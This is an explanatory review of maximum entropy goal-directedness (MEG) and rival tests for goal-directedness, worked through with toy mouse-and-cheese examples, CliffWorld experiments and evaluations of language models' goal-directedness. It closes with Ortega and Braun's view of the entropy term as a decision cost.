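Maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning produces a single policy and the weights of an inferred utility function, so it suits identifying an agent's goal. Maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) instead measures how strongly an agent's behaviour supports a goal that the observer already has in mind, which need not be a weighted sum of features.

If the utility function goes straight into the softmax rule with β fixed at 1, how well it predicts behaviour depends on the units of utility. For the perfect mouse, MacDermott and colleagues give an average log-probability of −0.13 when cheese is worth ±1 and −0.018 when it is worth ±2, so the same mouse would seem more goal-directed after a change of units. For the 80% mouse, the fixed model beats random prediction by 0.17 nats with utilities of ±1 but does 0.13 nats worse than random with ±2, because it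 then gives errors a probability of only 2%.

With the whole family available, doubling the utilities halves the β of the best prediction, from 0.69 to 0.35, but leaves the policy and the score unchanged. To prove this, let U be the old utility function and aU + b the new one, with a not equal to zero. The policies with an expected U of u are exactly those with an expected aU + b of au + b. The most random policy among them is the same in either case, so the two families are identical.

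### The bounds, and a mistaken proof

MEG is never negative and never exceeds the sum of log k over the agent's decisions. The upper limit holds because log-probabilities are at most zero, so even a perfect prediction can only remove the surprise that random prediction would leave. An agent reaches this limit if it follows the only optimal policy. Because no other policy does as well, that policy must be in the family, and it predicts the agent's behaviour perfectly.

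A reader objected in an online forum that the paper's original proof of the lower limit could not be correct, because a prediction can do arbitrarily badly if it gives almost no probability to an action that then occurs. One of the paper's authors agreed that the proof was wrong, maintained that the result was true, and replaced the argument. The new proof relies on the fact that random behaviour has the highest entropy of all behaviours that perform equally well. Random behaviour therefore belongs to every family, and since MEG uses the best prediction in the family, the score cannot fall below that of random prediction, which is zero.

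The same reader was uneasy that a system can reach the maximum score only if the optimal policy is unique. Suppose a mouse faces four levers, two of which drop cheese, and always presses the same working lever. Its behaviour is perfectly predictable and earns the most utility possible. But the maximum-entropy policy for that level of success presses each working lever half the time, so the mouse scores log 4 − log 2 = 0.69. If only one lever worked and the mouse always pressed it, the score would be log 4 = 1.39. The author defended this difference by saying that a system is more likely to arrive at an optimal policy by accident when there are many of them. If all four levers drop cheese, every policy is optimal, so always pressing the same one is no evidence that the mouse wants cheese.

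The author also recalled, without having a proof available, that MEG rises with expected utility for agents that do better than chance and falls with it for agents that do worse. In Markov decision processes, this follows from the previous section. As expected utility rises, the highest possible entropy falls at a rate of β, so MEG rises at the same rate. β is positive above chance and negative below it.

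### Goals that the system cannot affect

The third property that MacDermott and colleagues prove implies that a mouse cannot be goal-directed towards tomorrow's weather, because its decisions cannot affect the weather. When no causal path leads from the decisions to the utility, every policy has the same expected utility. The family of maximum-entropy policies then contains only the uniform policy, which is the most random, so the score is zero whatever the mouse does.

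Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that this is enough. They consider three variations of the mouse-and-cheese grid, in which the cheese is missing, a stone replaces the mouse, or a black hole replaces the cheese and swallows the mouse whichever way it moves. They argue that random behaviour is indistinguishable from optimal behaviour in each case, so without further qualification any agent would count as goal-directed towards anything outside its influence.

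MEG measures how far goal-based predictions beat chance, and none can beat it here. These cases would be a serious problem if MEG measured optimality itself. The stone has only one option, so its maximum score is log 1, or 0. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the theorem may deal with the stone, but think that whether it covers the black hole depends on what counts as affecting the utility. One could draw an arrow from the mouse's move to the outcome, and the theorem as worded would then not apply. Its proof would still work, because it requires only that every policy yields the same utility, so the score is zero with or without the arrow.

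They also point out, correctly, that zero is the highest possible score in these cases, so it does not show that the mouse lacks the goal. In an empty grid, a mouse that would run to any cheese it saw and a mouse that ignores cheese both score zero, and MEG can distinguish them only if the grid contains cheese.

### A mouse that avoids cheese

In the table above, a mouse that never goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the same as one that always does. The family includes policies with negative β, which do worse than chance, and the one that always avoids the cheese predicts this mouse perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues accept this result because they want to measure how unlikely it is that a policy's performance on some utility function came about by accident, and missing the cheese every time takes as much information about its position as finding it every time.

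They also describe a signed variant for those who would call the avoiding mouse negatively goal-directed. It multiplies the score by −1 when the agent does worse than a random policy, so a mouse that goes to the cheese 20% of the time gets −0.19. A later measure, from *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025), also gives negative scores to worse-than-random performance. The sign matters when asking whether a system pursues one particular goal, because pursuing that goal and working against it have opposite consequences. It makes no difference when any goal counts, because avoiding cheese is then also a goal.

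### When the observer does not know the goal

An observer often suspects that a system has a goal but cannot specify it. MacDermott and colleagues' example is a content recommender that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. For such cases, they calculate MEG for every utility function in a chosen class and take the highest score. Adding functions to the class can raise this score but never lower it.

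A natural class is all utility functions that depend on certain target variables. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three such functions, because changes of scale do not matter. They represent preferring cheese, preferring its absence, and indifference. The first two give the same score and indifference gives zero, so the 80% mouse again scores 0.19. Richer targets allow more possible goals, and choosing the targets well becomes more important.

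Now suppose there are two levers, equally likely to drop cheese, and a light that turns green when the left one will and red when the right one will. The mouse always presses the correct lever. With cheese as the target, MEG is log 2, or 0.69. With the lever's position as the target, MEG is zero, because a mouse that cared only about position would ignore the light, and the best prediction for such a mouse is that it presses each lever half the time. Adding the light to the target restores the score to 0.69, because the goal can then be "left when green, right when red". MacDermott and colleagues similarly point out that when a system takes instructions, MEG captures its full goal-directedness only if the target includes the instruction.

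The lever matters to the mouse only as a means to cheese. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) describes a formal concept for such cases, the instrumental control incentive, which identifies the variables an agent has reason to influence to increase its utility. The mouse has this incentive for the lever even in the example with the light, where MEG towards the lever alone is zero. An agent can therefore have reason to control a variable without appearing goal-directed towards it.

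MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG towards an intermediate variable is at least as high as MEG towards the final target if someone who knew the intermediate variable would learn nothing more about the target from the decision. They call the intermediate goal pseudo-terminal because no one could distinguish it from a goal pursued for its own sake by observing behaviour alone. The example with the light does not meet the condition, since the light affects both the mouse's move and which lever works.

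The proof turns a utility function for the target into one for the intermediate variable. Suppose cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth −1, and a single lever drops cheese 90% of the time when pressed and never otherwise. Pressing is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8 on average, and not pressing is worth −1. If we assign these numbers to the lever's position, every policy has the same expected utility as before. So every maximum-entropy policy for cheese is also a maximum-entropy policy for some utility function over the lever. The lever may also have other maximum-entropy policies, so its best prediction is at least as good as the best one for cheese.

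A system can score much higher for directedness towards an intermediate variable than towards a later goal. A mouse that always presses the leftmost of four levers, two of which give cheese, scores 0.69 towards cheese and 1.39 towards the lever's position. MacDermott and colleagues take the theorem to mean that observers need not look arbitrarily far into the future for evidence of goals, since an agent with a goal for next week must also appear directed towards some state of the world tomorrow. This holds only if tomorrow's state is described in enough detail to meet the theorem's condition.

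### Computing MEG

In a Markov decision process the only unknown in the known-goal case is β. The procedure corrects β repeatedly, in proportion to the gap between the agent's expected utility and the model's, and solves the soft Bellman equation again after each correction. This works because the derivative of the average log-probability with respect to β is

(agent's expected utility) − (model's expected utility)

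One can check this directly for the mouse. The average log-probability is 0.6β − log(exp(β) + exp(−β)), and its derivative is 0.6 minus the expected utility of the softmax policy. At β = 0, the expected utility is 0, so the derivative is 0.6. With a step size of 1, β moves to 0.60, where the expected utility is 0.54. The next values of β are 0.66 and 0.68, and they settle at log 2, or 0.69. The average log-probability is a concave function of β, so the procedure cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum.

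For a perfect agent, the best β is infinite, so the procedure never reaches it, but the score still converges. At β = 3, the perfect mouse already scores 0.691 out of a possible 0.693 nats.

If the goal is unknown, a neural network can represent the utility function. The procedure then alternates between adjusting β and updating the network, much as inverse reinforcement learning updates its weights. The objective may now have many local maxima, and the search can stop at a poor one, so the result is a lower bound on the true score. Neither version needs an explicit causal diagram, but both need access to the environment as well as observations of the agent, because the observer has to find out how other policies would have fared there.

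### Two experiments on a windy cliff

MacDermott and colleagues tested the procedure in CliffWorld, a 4 by 10 grid. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff. At each step, wind has a 30% chance of pushing the agent an extra square up. The goal square gives a reward of +10, cliff squares −10 and all others −1. For unknown-utility MEG, a network with one hidden layer of 256 units assigned a utility to each state.

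The researchers built the goal into these policies themselves, so the experiments can test whether the scores behave as the definition implies, but not whether MEG separates things people regard as agents from things they do not.

The first experiment made an agent gradually more erratic by raising ε, the probability that it took a random action at each step. Otherwise it took the best action. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the figures after the ± signs are two standard deviations and reflect the network's random starting weights. The known-utility calculation has no random element.

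| ε | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 ± 0.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 17.4 ± 0.2 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 ± 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 6.2 ± 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 ± 0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 1.0 ± 0.003 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 ± 0.002 |
| 0.8 | 0.001 | 0.10 ± 0.003 |
| 0.9 | 0.008 | 0.091 ± 0.007 |

Both scores fall towards zero as the agent becomes more random, as expected. More surprisingly, an agent that takes the best action at least 90% of the time scores only 2.4 for the goal it was built to pursue, but 26.1 for some other utility function. This is probably because known-utility MEG depends only on how much reward the agent earns. Random steps beside a cliff lose a lot of reward. A softmax agent would mostly avoid them, so it could earn the same modest reward while acting far more randomly. That makes it a poor model of an agent that usually heads straight for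 the goal. The network can search for a utility function that fits the agent's behaviour better.

In the second experiment, the researchers used optimal policies and made the task easier by extending the goal from one square to four, along the top row and down the last column.

| Goal squares | Known-utility MEG | Unknown-utility MEG |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
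| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

Known-utility MEG drops by about half as the goal grows to cover more squares. More policies do well when the goal is larger, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate effort, just as with the second working lever. MacDermott and colleagues say the score falls as the task gets easier, but it rises slightly between three squares and four, and they do not explain the rise.

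Unknown-utility MEG stays between 32 and 36 throughout. The researchers mapped where the optimal agent spends its time and found that, even with four goal squares, it consistently aims for the nearest few. A utility function that rewards only those squares predicts its path more precisely than the real reward does. Fewer policies do well by that narrower standard, so meeting it is stronger evidence of goal-directedness. A high unknown-utility score is therefore evidence that the agent is directed towards something, but the best-fitting utility function may be narrower than the goal that produced the behaviour.

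With one goal square, the known-utility score of 37.8 is higher than the unknown-utility score of 34.3, even allowing for the error bar. This could not happen if the search had included the real reward, because unknown-utility MEG is the highest score that any utility function in the class achieves. Either the network could not represent the real reward closely enough or the search stopped at a local maximum. In a larger environment where nobody knows the real reward, an observer could not use this comparison to detect that the search had fallen short.

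## How does this measure compare with other tests for goals, and where does it fail?

MEG compares a goal with only one alternative, random behaviour. Other tests are designed to distinguish pursuing a goal from behaviour that is predictable without one. Under MEG, a toy car that turns right at every wall might happen to take the shortest route to the cheese, and it would then score as highly as a mouse that could find cheese anywhere.

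### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare the goal with a mechanical explanation. A device, in their terms, is a rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an agent is a system they describe by the utility function it optimises. They start with even odds and apply Bayes' rule:

P(agent | behaviour) = P(behaviour | agent) / [P(behaviour | agent) + P(behaviour | device)]

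The probability under "agent" is an average over possible goals and levels of skill. At each level, the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks another action at random. Unlike the softmax rule, this makes serious mistakes as likely as minor ones. The probability under "device" is an average over tables of responses, which give the probability of each action in every situation the device can distinguish.

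Suppose a mouse gets the cheese on all of 20 trials, ten with the cheese on each side. Random movement would produce this record about once in a million attempts. The agent model gives the record a probability of 1/21. A reflex device that responds separately to "cheese on the left" and "cheese on the right" gives it 1/11 × 1/11, or 1/121. The probability that the mouse is an agent is therefore only 85%. Although the record all but rules out chance, it is weak evidence against a reflex because the reflex is almost as simple as the goal.

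Orseau and colleagues cite Dennett's thermostat as a borderline case for the same reason. A goal explains more when it replaces a long list of rules. The network that chooses moves in the Go program AlphaGo is entirely reactive and can play well without looking ahead, but "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than its millions of weights.

The test used a triangle moving through a small grid with four coloured balloons, each a possible goal. A device could respond only to its last move and whatever was directly in front of it. The table gives the total surprise of each path in nats, so the lower number indicates the better explanation.

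| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The Bayesian test and MEG give different results for the random path. Predicting all four directions with equal probability would give a surprise of 138.6 nats, and neither explanation does better than that. MEG would therefore be close to zero, but the Bayesian test still classes the triangle as a device with probability 0.92, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability between the two explanations.

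The verdict also depends on which agents and devices the observer considers. One path headed for the magenta balloon and then turned towards the green one. The device model had a surprise of 64.5 nats and the agent model 92.1, but allowing the agent to change its goal reduced the agent model's surprise to 30.3. An observer could also count every computer program as a possible device and give shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs work out the best action for a goal, so the agent explanation's advantage can never exceed the penalty for the length of such a program. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run.

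### Does the system adapt?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that a test based only on what a system does may count a rock as an agent if it happens to be the right size to block a pipe, because that size is optimal for stopping the water. MEG has the same problem. If an observer treats the rock's size as a choice among ten sizes, only one of which blocks the pipe, the rock gets the maximum score of log 10.

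Kenton and colleagues define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions affected the world differently. The rock does not meet this definition, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. Their example of an agent is a mouse that chooses which way to go on ice. It slips in the wrong direction 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.3. If an experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it should switch to choosing left. It should also switch if the ice changes instead, so that the mouse slips 75% of the time.

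Further interventions distinguish ends from means. If the experimenter makes the mouse's position irrelevant to whether it gets cheese, a mouse that wants cheese should stop responding to changes in the ice, whereas one that wants to be on the right should keep responding. Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure finds the correct decisions and utilities under certain assumptions, two of which are demanding. Every agent must respond optimally to every change, and the experimenter must be able to make any variable depend on its causes in any way. MEG requires neither, and it gives imperfect agents a graded score instead of a yes or no.

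A thermostat is not an agent by this test, because it would keep cooling a cold room if someone connected it to a cooler instead of a heater. Its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with its design process as an agent. For the same reason, they count the training process of a game-playing program as an agent, but usually not the finished program, whose policy no longer changes.

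MacDermott and colleagues object that the procedure's answer depends on which variables the observer labels as "mechanisms", meaning settings that determine how other variables behave. The procedure does not define what makes something a mechanism. In their example, a mouse that sees where the cheese is counts as an agent only if the observer labels the cheese's position a mechanism, although the causal relationships are the same either way.

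Adaptation can also reveal what an agent believes. Levine describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents with a known utility function. If such an agent does nearly as well as possible after each of a large set of changes to its environment, an observer can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from the agent's choices alone. For example, a doctor might choose between two treatments when a hidden condition determines which one works. By varying how common the condition is and noting when the doctor switches treatments, the observer learns how effective the doctor believes each treatment is.

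### Looking inside

*Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) gives conditions for consistently interpreting a machine's internal states as beliefs. The beliefs must update according to Bayes' rule, and the machine's actions must be optimal given those beliefs and some reward.

Suppose a mouse has a counter that goes up by one when it smells cheese on the left and down by one when it smells cheese on the right. The mouse stays on the left of its cage while the count is positive and on the right while the count is negative. If we assume that each smell is correct 80% of the time, we can interpret a count of n as odds of 4ⁿ to 1 that the cheese is on the left. Each new smell then changes the odds exactly as Bayes' rule requires. This interpretation remains valid even if the mouse's nose is correct only 60% of the time, because Biehl and Virgo require beliefs to be consistent,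 not true. However, if the counter stops at 3, the interpretation fails at the fourth left smell in a row because the odds no longer change, even though the mouse's position is still correct.

This test needs no access to the environment, but it requires complete knowledge of the machine's internal workings and excludes approximate reasoning. It is also trivially easy to satisfy, because any behaviour is optimal if nothing is hidden and every action earns the same reward. Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to a machine together with an interpretation, so someone must still choose an informative interpretation. A later paper in the same line of research, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets only outward behaviour, without internal states.

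*Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) trains a classifier to recognise goal-directed policies. Xu and Rivera generate some policies at random and others by finding a near-optimal policy for a randomly chosen reward function. They also use sparse reward functions, which reward only a few states, because doing well on these takes planning further ahead. A policy's score is the ratio of its probability under a more goal-directed way of generating policies to its probability under a less goal-directed one. If the two ways are equally common and the classifier gives the more goal-directed one a probability of 0.8, the score is 0.8/0.2 = 4.

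In 10,000 small decision problems, each with 10 states and 4 actions, the most useful clue was whether a policy got stuck repeating an action that left it in the same state. Policies that kept more states within reach also tended to score higher. Xu and Rivera then trained versions of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems. Some versions received a training signal from only one token (a word or part of a word) in each text, and others from every token. A classifier given the models' activations, the numbers they compute while processing text, could distinguish these versions, even on a different set of problems. It placed versions trained on ten tokens between the two. This shows that sparse training can be detected in a language model's activations, but not that it makes the model pursue goals.

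Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that such classifiers can work, because different systems may implement the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and classifiers identified the task from the networks' weights no better than chance. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's method, which uses activations from versions of a single model. Networks can compute the same function with very different weights, so a goal that is hard to detect from the weights may still be detectable from the activations.

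### Language models that do less than they can

A mouse might miss the cheese because it does not care about it or because it has a poor sense of smell. Suppose smell leads the mouse to the right place 80% of the time, and it always follows the smell. If the observer's causal diagram has the mouse seeing the cheese directly, its MEG is 0.19 nats. If the diagram has it sensing only the smell, following the smell is the best policy and its MEG is 0.69 nats. MEG can therefore allow for limited information, provided the observer knows about it. Limits on planning or arithmetic are harder to represent in a causal diagram.

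*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* presents a score that allows for both by measuring ability separately:

goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance its abilities allow − random performance)

One task was to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one as often as it liked, with a typical error of 10%. Choosing at random would give a 15 cm tower on average. If a model measured well enough in separate tests to build a 17 cm tower, but built one of 16.5 cm, it would score 0.75. Other tasks involved dividing blocks into two towers of similar height and carrying out a plan despite distractions and actions that sometimes went wrong. The researchers ran eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic 30 times on each task with three, four and five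 blocks. They used 10,000 simulations to estimate how well each model could do given its abilities.

Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash, both since superseded, came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but measured each only once. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

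The models ranked similarly across tasks, which suggests that the score reflects something about the models as well as the tasks. But the interpretation assumes that a model tries at least as hard on a short test as on a long task. Training also gives models other aims, such as keeping answers short, and a model that stops measuring early may be pursuing one of these.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied both the behaviour and the activations of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. They asked it to move to a goal square ten times on each of 300 grids. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and from fully open to maze-like, and the whole grid was always visible to the model. On average, 97% of its moves were optimal on the smallest grids and 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting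 a grid made no significant difference.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. When there was no door, it still picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. Given two equally short paths, it picked up the key in 67% of attempts. They suggest that the model associates keys with progress in games. A score based only on the goal square would count the detours as errors. Unknown-utility MEG could test whether a goal of collecting keys predicts the detours better.

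To test whether the model's errors came from mistaken beliefs about the grid, the researchers trained a small network to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. It identified about 70% of the squares correctly. They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on the reconstructed grid. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 58% on average were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that the model was often pursuing the goal based on inaccurate beliefs about the grid. But an inaccurate reconstruction will make some wrong moves look right by chance, and overall the real grid explained the model's moves slightly better than the single most probable reconstruction. Altering the activations at one layer also did not change the moves, so the experiment does not show that the model was using the reconstructed grid.

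Neither study computes MEG. MacDermott and colleagues tested it only on the small CliffWorld grid and warn that it may require too much computation in large environments. They hope to apply it to neural networks by using utility functions that depend on a network's internal states. Arghal and colleagues used grids that are small Markov decision processes, so it should be feasible to calculate MEG for a language model acting in them.

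### Which variables, and how finely described?

A mouse that always turns left, wherever the cheese is, gets the highest possible MEG for a utility function that rewards turning left. More generally, MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for its own actions if the observer allows enough utility functions. Measuring how directed a language model is towards the text it writes would therefore be uninformative. They avoid this problem by choosing target variables that exclude the system's actions, and mention penalising complicated utility functions as an alternative. The score may also be misleadingly low if the observer leaves out the variable that the system's goal concerns.

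MEG also depends on how detailed the target is. Rajcic and Søgaard ask how a test could tell whether the mouse wants this cheese or any cheese, now or later. Suppose the mouse can see through four doors, with cheddar behind one, brie behind another and nothing behind the other two, and it always chooses the cheddar. As with the four levers, MEG is 0.69 nats if the target is whether the mouse gets cheese and 1.39 if the target distinguishes the cheeses. For a mouse that chooses cheddar and brie equally often, both targets give 0.69, so distinguishing the cheeses adds nothing.

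MEG can therefore distinguish a desire for cheddar from a desire for cheese, but only when the mouse can choose between cheddar and other cheeses. If cheddar is the only cheese available, the two goals predict the same behaviour. Adding detail to a goal never lowers its score, so the observer needs some other reason to stop. The method of Orseau and colleagues provides one, since dividing the prior probability among more goals leaves less for each.

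### Situations that never arose

MEG measures how well a goal predicts a system's behaviour in the situations it actually encounters. Suppose two mice have identical policies except at the first junction. One turns left into a maze, where a single mistake would lose it the cheese, and chooses correctly at all 50 further junctions. The other turns right into an empty room and wanders at random. The first mouse scores about 35 nats for directedness towards cheese and the second at most 0.7, although the second would have run the maze just as well.

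A goal can also fit the observed behaviour and still be the wrong one. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that reliably finds cheese but is only aware of looking for something yellow. As long as all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, the two goals predict the mouse's behaviour equally well. Putting the cheese and the colour in different places would distinguish the two goals. MacDermott and colleagues suggest calculating MEG after interventions like those of Kenton and colleagues, but leave this to future work.

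Measuring MEG requires access to the environment even without such interventions, because recordings of a mouse that always turned left do not show what it would have found on the right. This is a minor obstacle in a simulation but a serious one for wild animals or software already in use.

### Can anyone measure goal-directedness objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score describes how well a system fits a model someone has chosen, not a property of the system.

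Some of the cases they use to support this do not count against MEG, which is zero for the empty grid, the stone and the black hole. They suggest that measuring ability separately, as the language-model study did, could deal with the stone and the black hole. But random, actual and best performance are equal in both cases, so the study's formula gives 0/0.

Rajcic and Søgaard describe a harder case, in which two mice can both smell the cheese and each responds to what the other does. They argue that the causal diagram then contains a loop, and that working out how rational mice would play quickly becomes infeasible. But an observer can score one mouse without solving the game. If the second mouse reacts only to moves it has already seen, the observer can treat it as part of the first mouse's environment. This is harder if the second mouse would learn a new strategy when the first one's policy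 changed. MEG compares the first mouse's policy with others it might have had, and the observer cannot then assume that the second mouse would behave the same way under each of them.

The remaining objection is that the observer chooses the target variables, the level of detail and the situations, and each choice can change the score. MacDermott and colleagues reply that MEG measures the evidence a set of variables provides about goal-directedness, so a low score need not mean that a system has no goal. They thereby concede that a mouse has no single score independent of these choices. But observers who make the same choices will get the same score. And whichever target variables they choose, a mouse that picks evenly among its options scores zero for every utility function, so they cannot find a goal in just any behaviour.

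If having a goal only means that ascribing one helps predict behaviour, as Dennett proposed, the score already measures that for the situations observed and isn't evidence of anything further. The reply, which treats the score as evidence, makes sense if the claim also covers other situations. For instance, the claim might be that the mouse would still find the cheese if someone moved it, which an experimenter can test.

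Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the measures may be useful in suitable settings. They would rather put systems in realistic multi-agent simulations and watch for features such as persistence. However, an observer who calls a mouse persistent has to say what it is persisting in, and so must again choose a goal and a level of detail.

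## Can the entropy term be explained as the cost of making a decision?

In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) argue that mistakes can be reasonable when finding the best action takes a lot of time or computation. For example, an antelope that considered every possible escape route would be eaten before it had finished. On this view, the entropy term in the softmax formula represents the resources the agent uses to decide, not an observer's ignorance.

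Their agent starts from a default distribution π₀, which describes what it would do without deliberating, and moves to a policy π. It pays in proportion to the KL divergence between the two, so it maximises

expected utility − (1/β) KL(π‖π₀)

If the earlier agent, with three actions worth 0, 1 and 2, has a uniform default and β = 0.83, each nat of divergence from that default subtracts 1/0.83, or about 1.20, units of utility from its objective.

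| Policy | Expected utility | Cost | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Softmax | 1.50 | 0.24 | 1.26 |
| Never the worst action, otherwise random | 1.50 | 0.49 | 1.01 |
| Always the best action | 2.00 | 1.32 | 0.68 |

At this value of β, always choosing the best action gives a lower net value than not deliberating at all. As β rises, the penalty for deliberation shrinks and the highest attainable net value approaches 2, the value of the best action.

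### Where the logarithm comes from

Ortega and Braun derive the cost from three axioms about narrowing down possibilities. The cost of reaching an outcome depends only on how probable it was beforehand, the costs of successive steps add up, and less probable outcomes cost more. If f(p) is the cost of bringing about an event of probability p, additivity requires

f(pq) = f(p) + f(q)

Choosing one of four equally likely doors must therefore cost the same as halving the set twice, and choosing one of eight the same as halving it three times. Only a logarithm satisfies all three axioms:

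f(p) = −(1/β) log p

Settling on action a has a cost of −(1/β) log π₀(a) if the agent starts from its default policy π₀, and −(1/β) log π(a) if it starts from the new policy π. Only shifting from π₀ to π has a lower cost, because the agent leaves the final choice of action to chance. For action a, the cost of the shift is the difference, (1/β) log [π(a)/π₀(a)]. Its average under π is the KL divergence D_KL(π‖π₀) divided by β.

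Ortega and Braun reach the same formula by another route. They treat each probability as the exponential of a negative cost and assume that an action's utility reduces its cost one for one. The new probabilities are then proportional to π₀(a) exp(βU(a)), which is the softmax rule, and they prove that this rule maximises utility minus KL cost. The axioms alone therefore do not produce the softmax rule, which also needs the assumption about how utility and cost combine. (In an earlier paper, Ortega and Braun (2011), in *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, placed similar axioms on gains in utility, which is closer to an axiomatic theory of choice itself.)

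The name "thermodynamics" comes from free energy, which in physics is average energy minus temperature times entropy. A system held at a fixed temperature settles where its free energy is lowest. If energy is negative utility and temperature is 1/β, the three-action agent has a free energy of −1.32 before the utilities are introduced and −2.58 after it adopts the softmax policy. The drop of 1.26 is the net value in the table. We can call this kind of free energy "free energy from constraints" to distinguish it from variational free energy, a bound on surprise that some neuroscientists use.

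Treating entropy as a cost changes the value of a choice. Suppose the mouse with β = 1 chooses between a corridor to the cheese and a junction with one empty exit. The junction now has a net value of 0.62, compared with 1 for the corridor, so the mouse chooses the junction 41% of the time. *Bounded Rational Decision-Making from Elementary Computations That Reduce Uncertainty* (Gottwald and Braun, 2019) shows that in any decision made in stages, the value of a later decision is its utility minus the cost of making it. A mouse that values having options for their own sake would favour the junction, so an experimenter could tell the two kinds of mouse apart by which route they choose more often.

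The same formula can also describe caution. For the softmax agent, (1/β) log [π(a)/π₀(a)] is 0.74 for the best action, −0.26 for the middle one and −1.26 for the worst. Subtracting these values from the utilities leaves 1.26 for all three. Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, prove that the agent acts as if an imaginary opponent could reduce the utility of each action, at a penalty that grows exponentially with the reduction. The opponent's best strategy is to make all the actions equally attractive, and its reductions equal the values above apart from a constant. An agent whose thinking uses no resources might therefore still follow the softmax rule to protect itself against a hostile environment.

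### Searching by trial and error

If the agent had to calculate the best trade-off between utility and thinking, it would face a harder problem than the original one, and solving that problem would also use resources. Ortega and Braun avoid this regress by assuming that the agent cannot reason about its resource use. It searches at random until its resources run out, and an outside observer can then describe the result as a trade-off.

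*Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (2015) gives a search procedure that follows the softmax rule exactly:

1. Draw an action from the default distribution.
2. Accept it with probability exp(β(U − best U)), where "best U" is the utility of the best action.
3. After a rejection, draw again.

The probability of drawing and accepting action a on one try is proportional to π₀(a) exp(βU(a)), so the accepted actions have softmax probabilities. In the example, the agent accepts the best action every time it is drawn, the middle one 43% of the time and the worst one 19% of the time. It accepts 54% of draws overall, so it needs about 1.85 draws on average to choose an action.

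This resembles what the economist Herbert Simon called satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. The agent doesn't have to compare all its actions, but it must know how good the best one is. If it mistakenly thought that an action worth 3 was available, it would make the same choices but need an average of 4.26 draws to reach them.

Draws are a natural measure of effort, and they do not grow in proportion to the KL divergence:

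| Expected utility | β | KL divergence (nats) | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.20 | 1.85 |
| 1.9 | 2.38 | 0.76 | 2.72 |
| 2.0 | ∞ | 1.10 | 3 |

When expected utility rises from 1.5 to 1.9, the KL divergence almost quadruples but the number of draws increases by only half. The exact relation is

log(average draws) = KL + β × (best utility − expected utility)

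With an expected utility of 1.5, this is 0.614 = 0.197 + 0.417, so most of the logarithm comes from the second term.

An agent can get the same expected utility, 1.5, from a simpler search that accepts the first action worth at least 1, and this takes only 1.5 draws on average. This search produces the policy in the first table that never takes the worst action, and its KL term is twice as large as the softmax policy's. An agent trying to limit its draws would therefore have no reason to use the softmax rule. The sampling procedure shows that a simple mechanism can produce softmax choices, but not that those choices keep the number of draws low.

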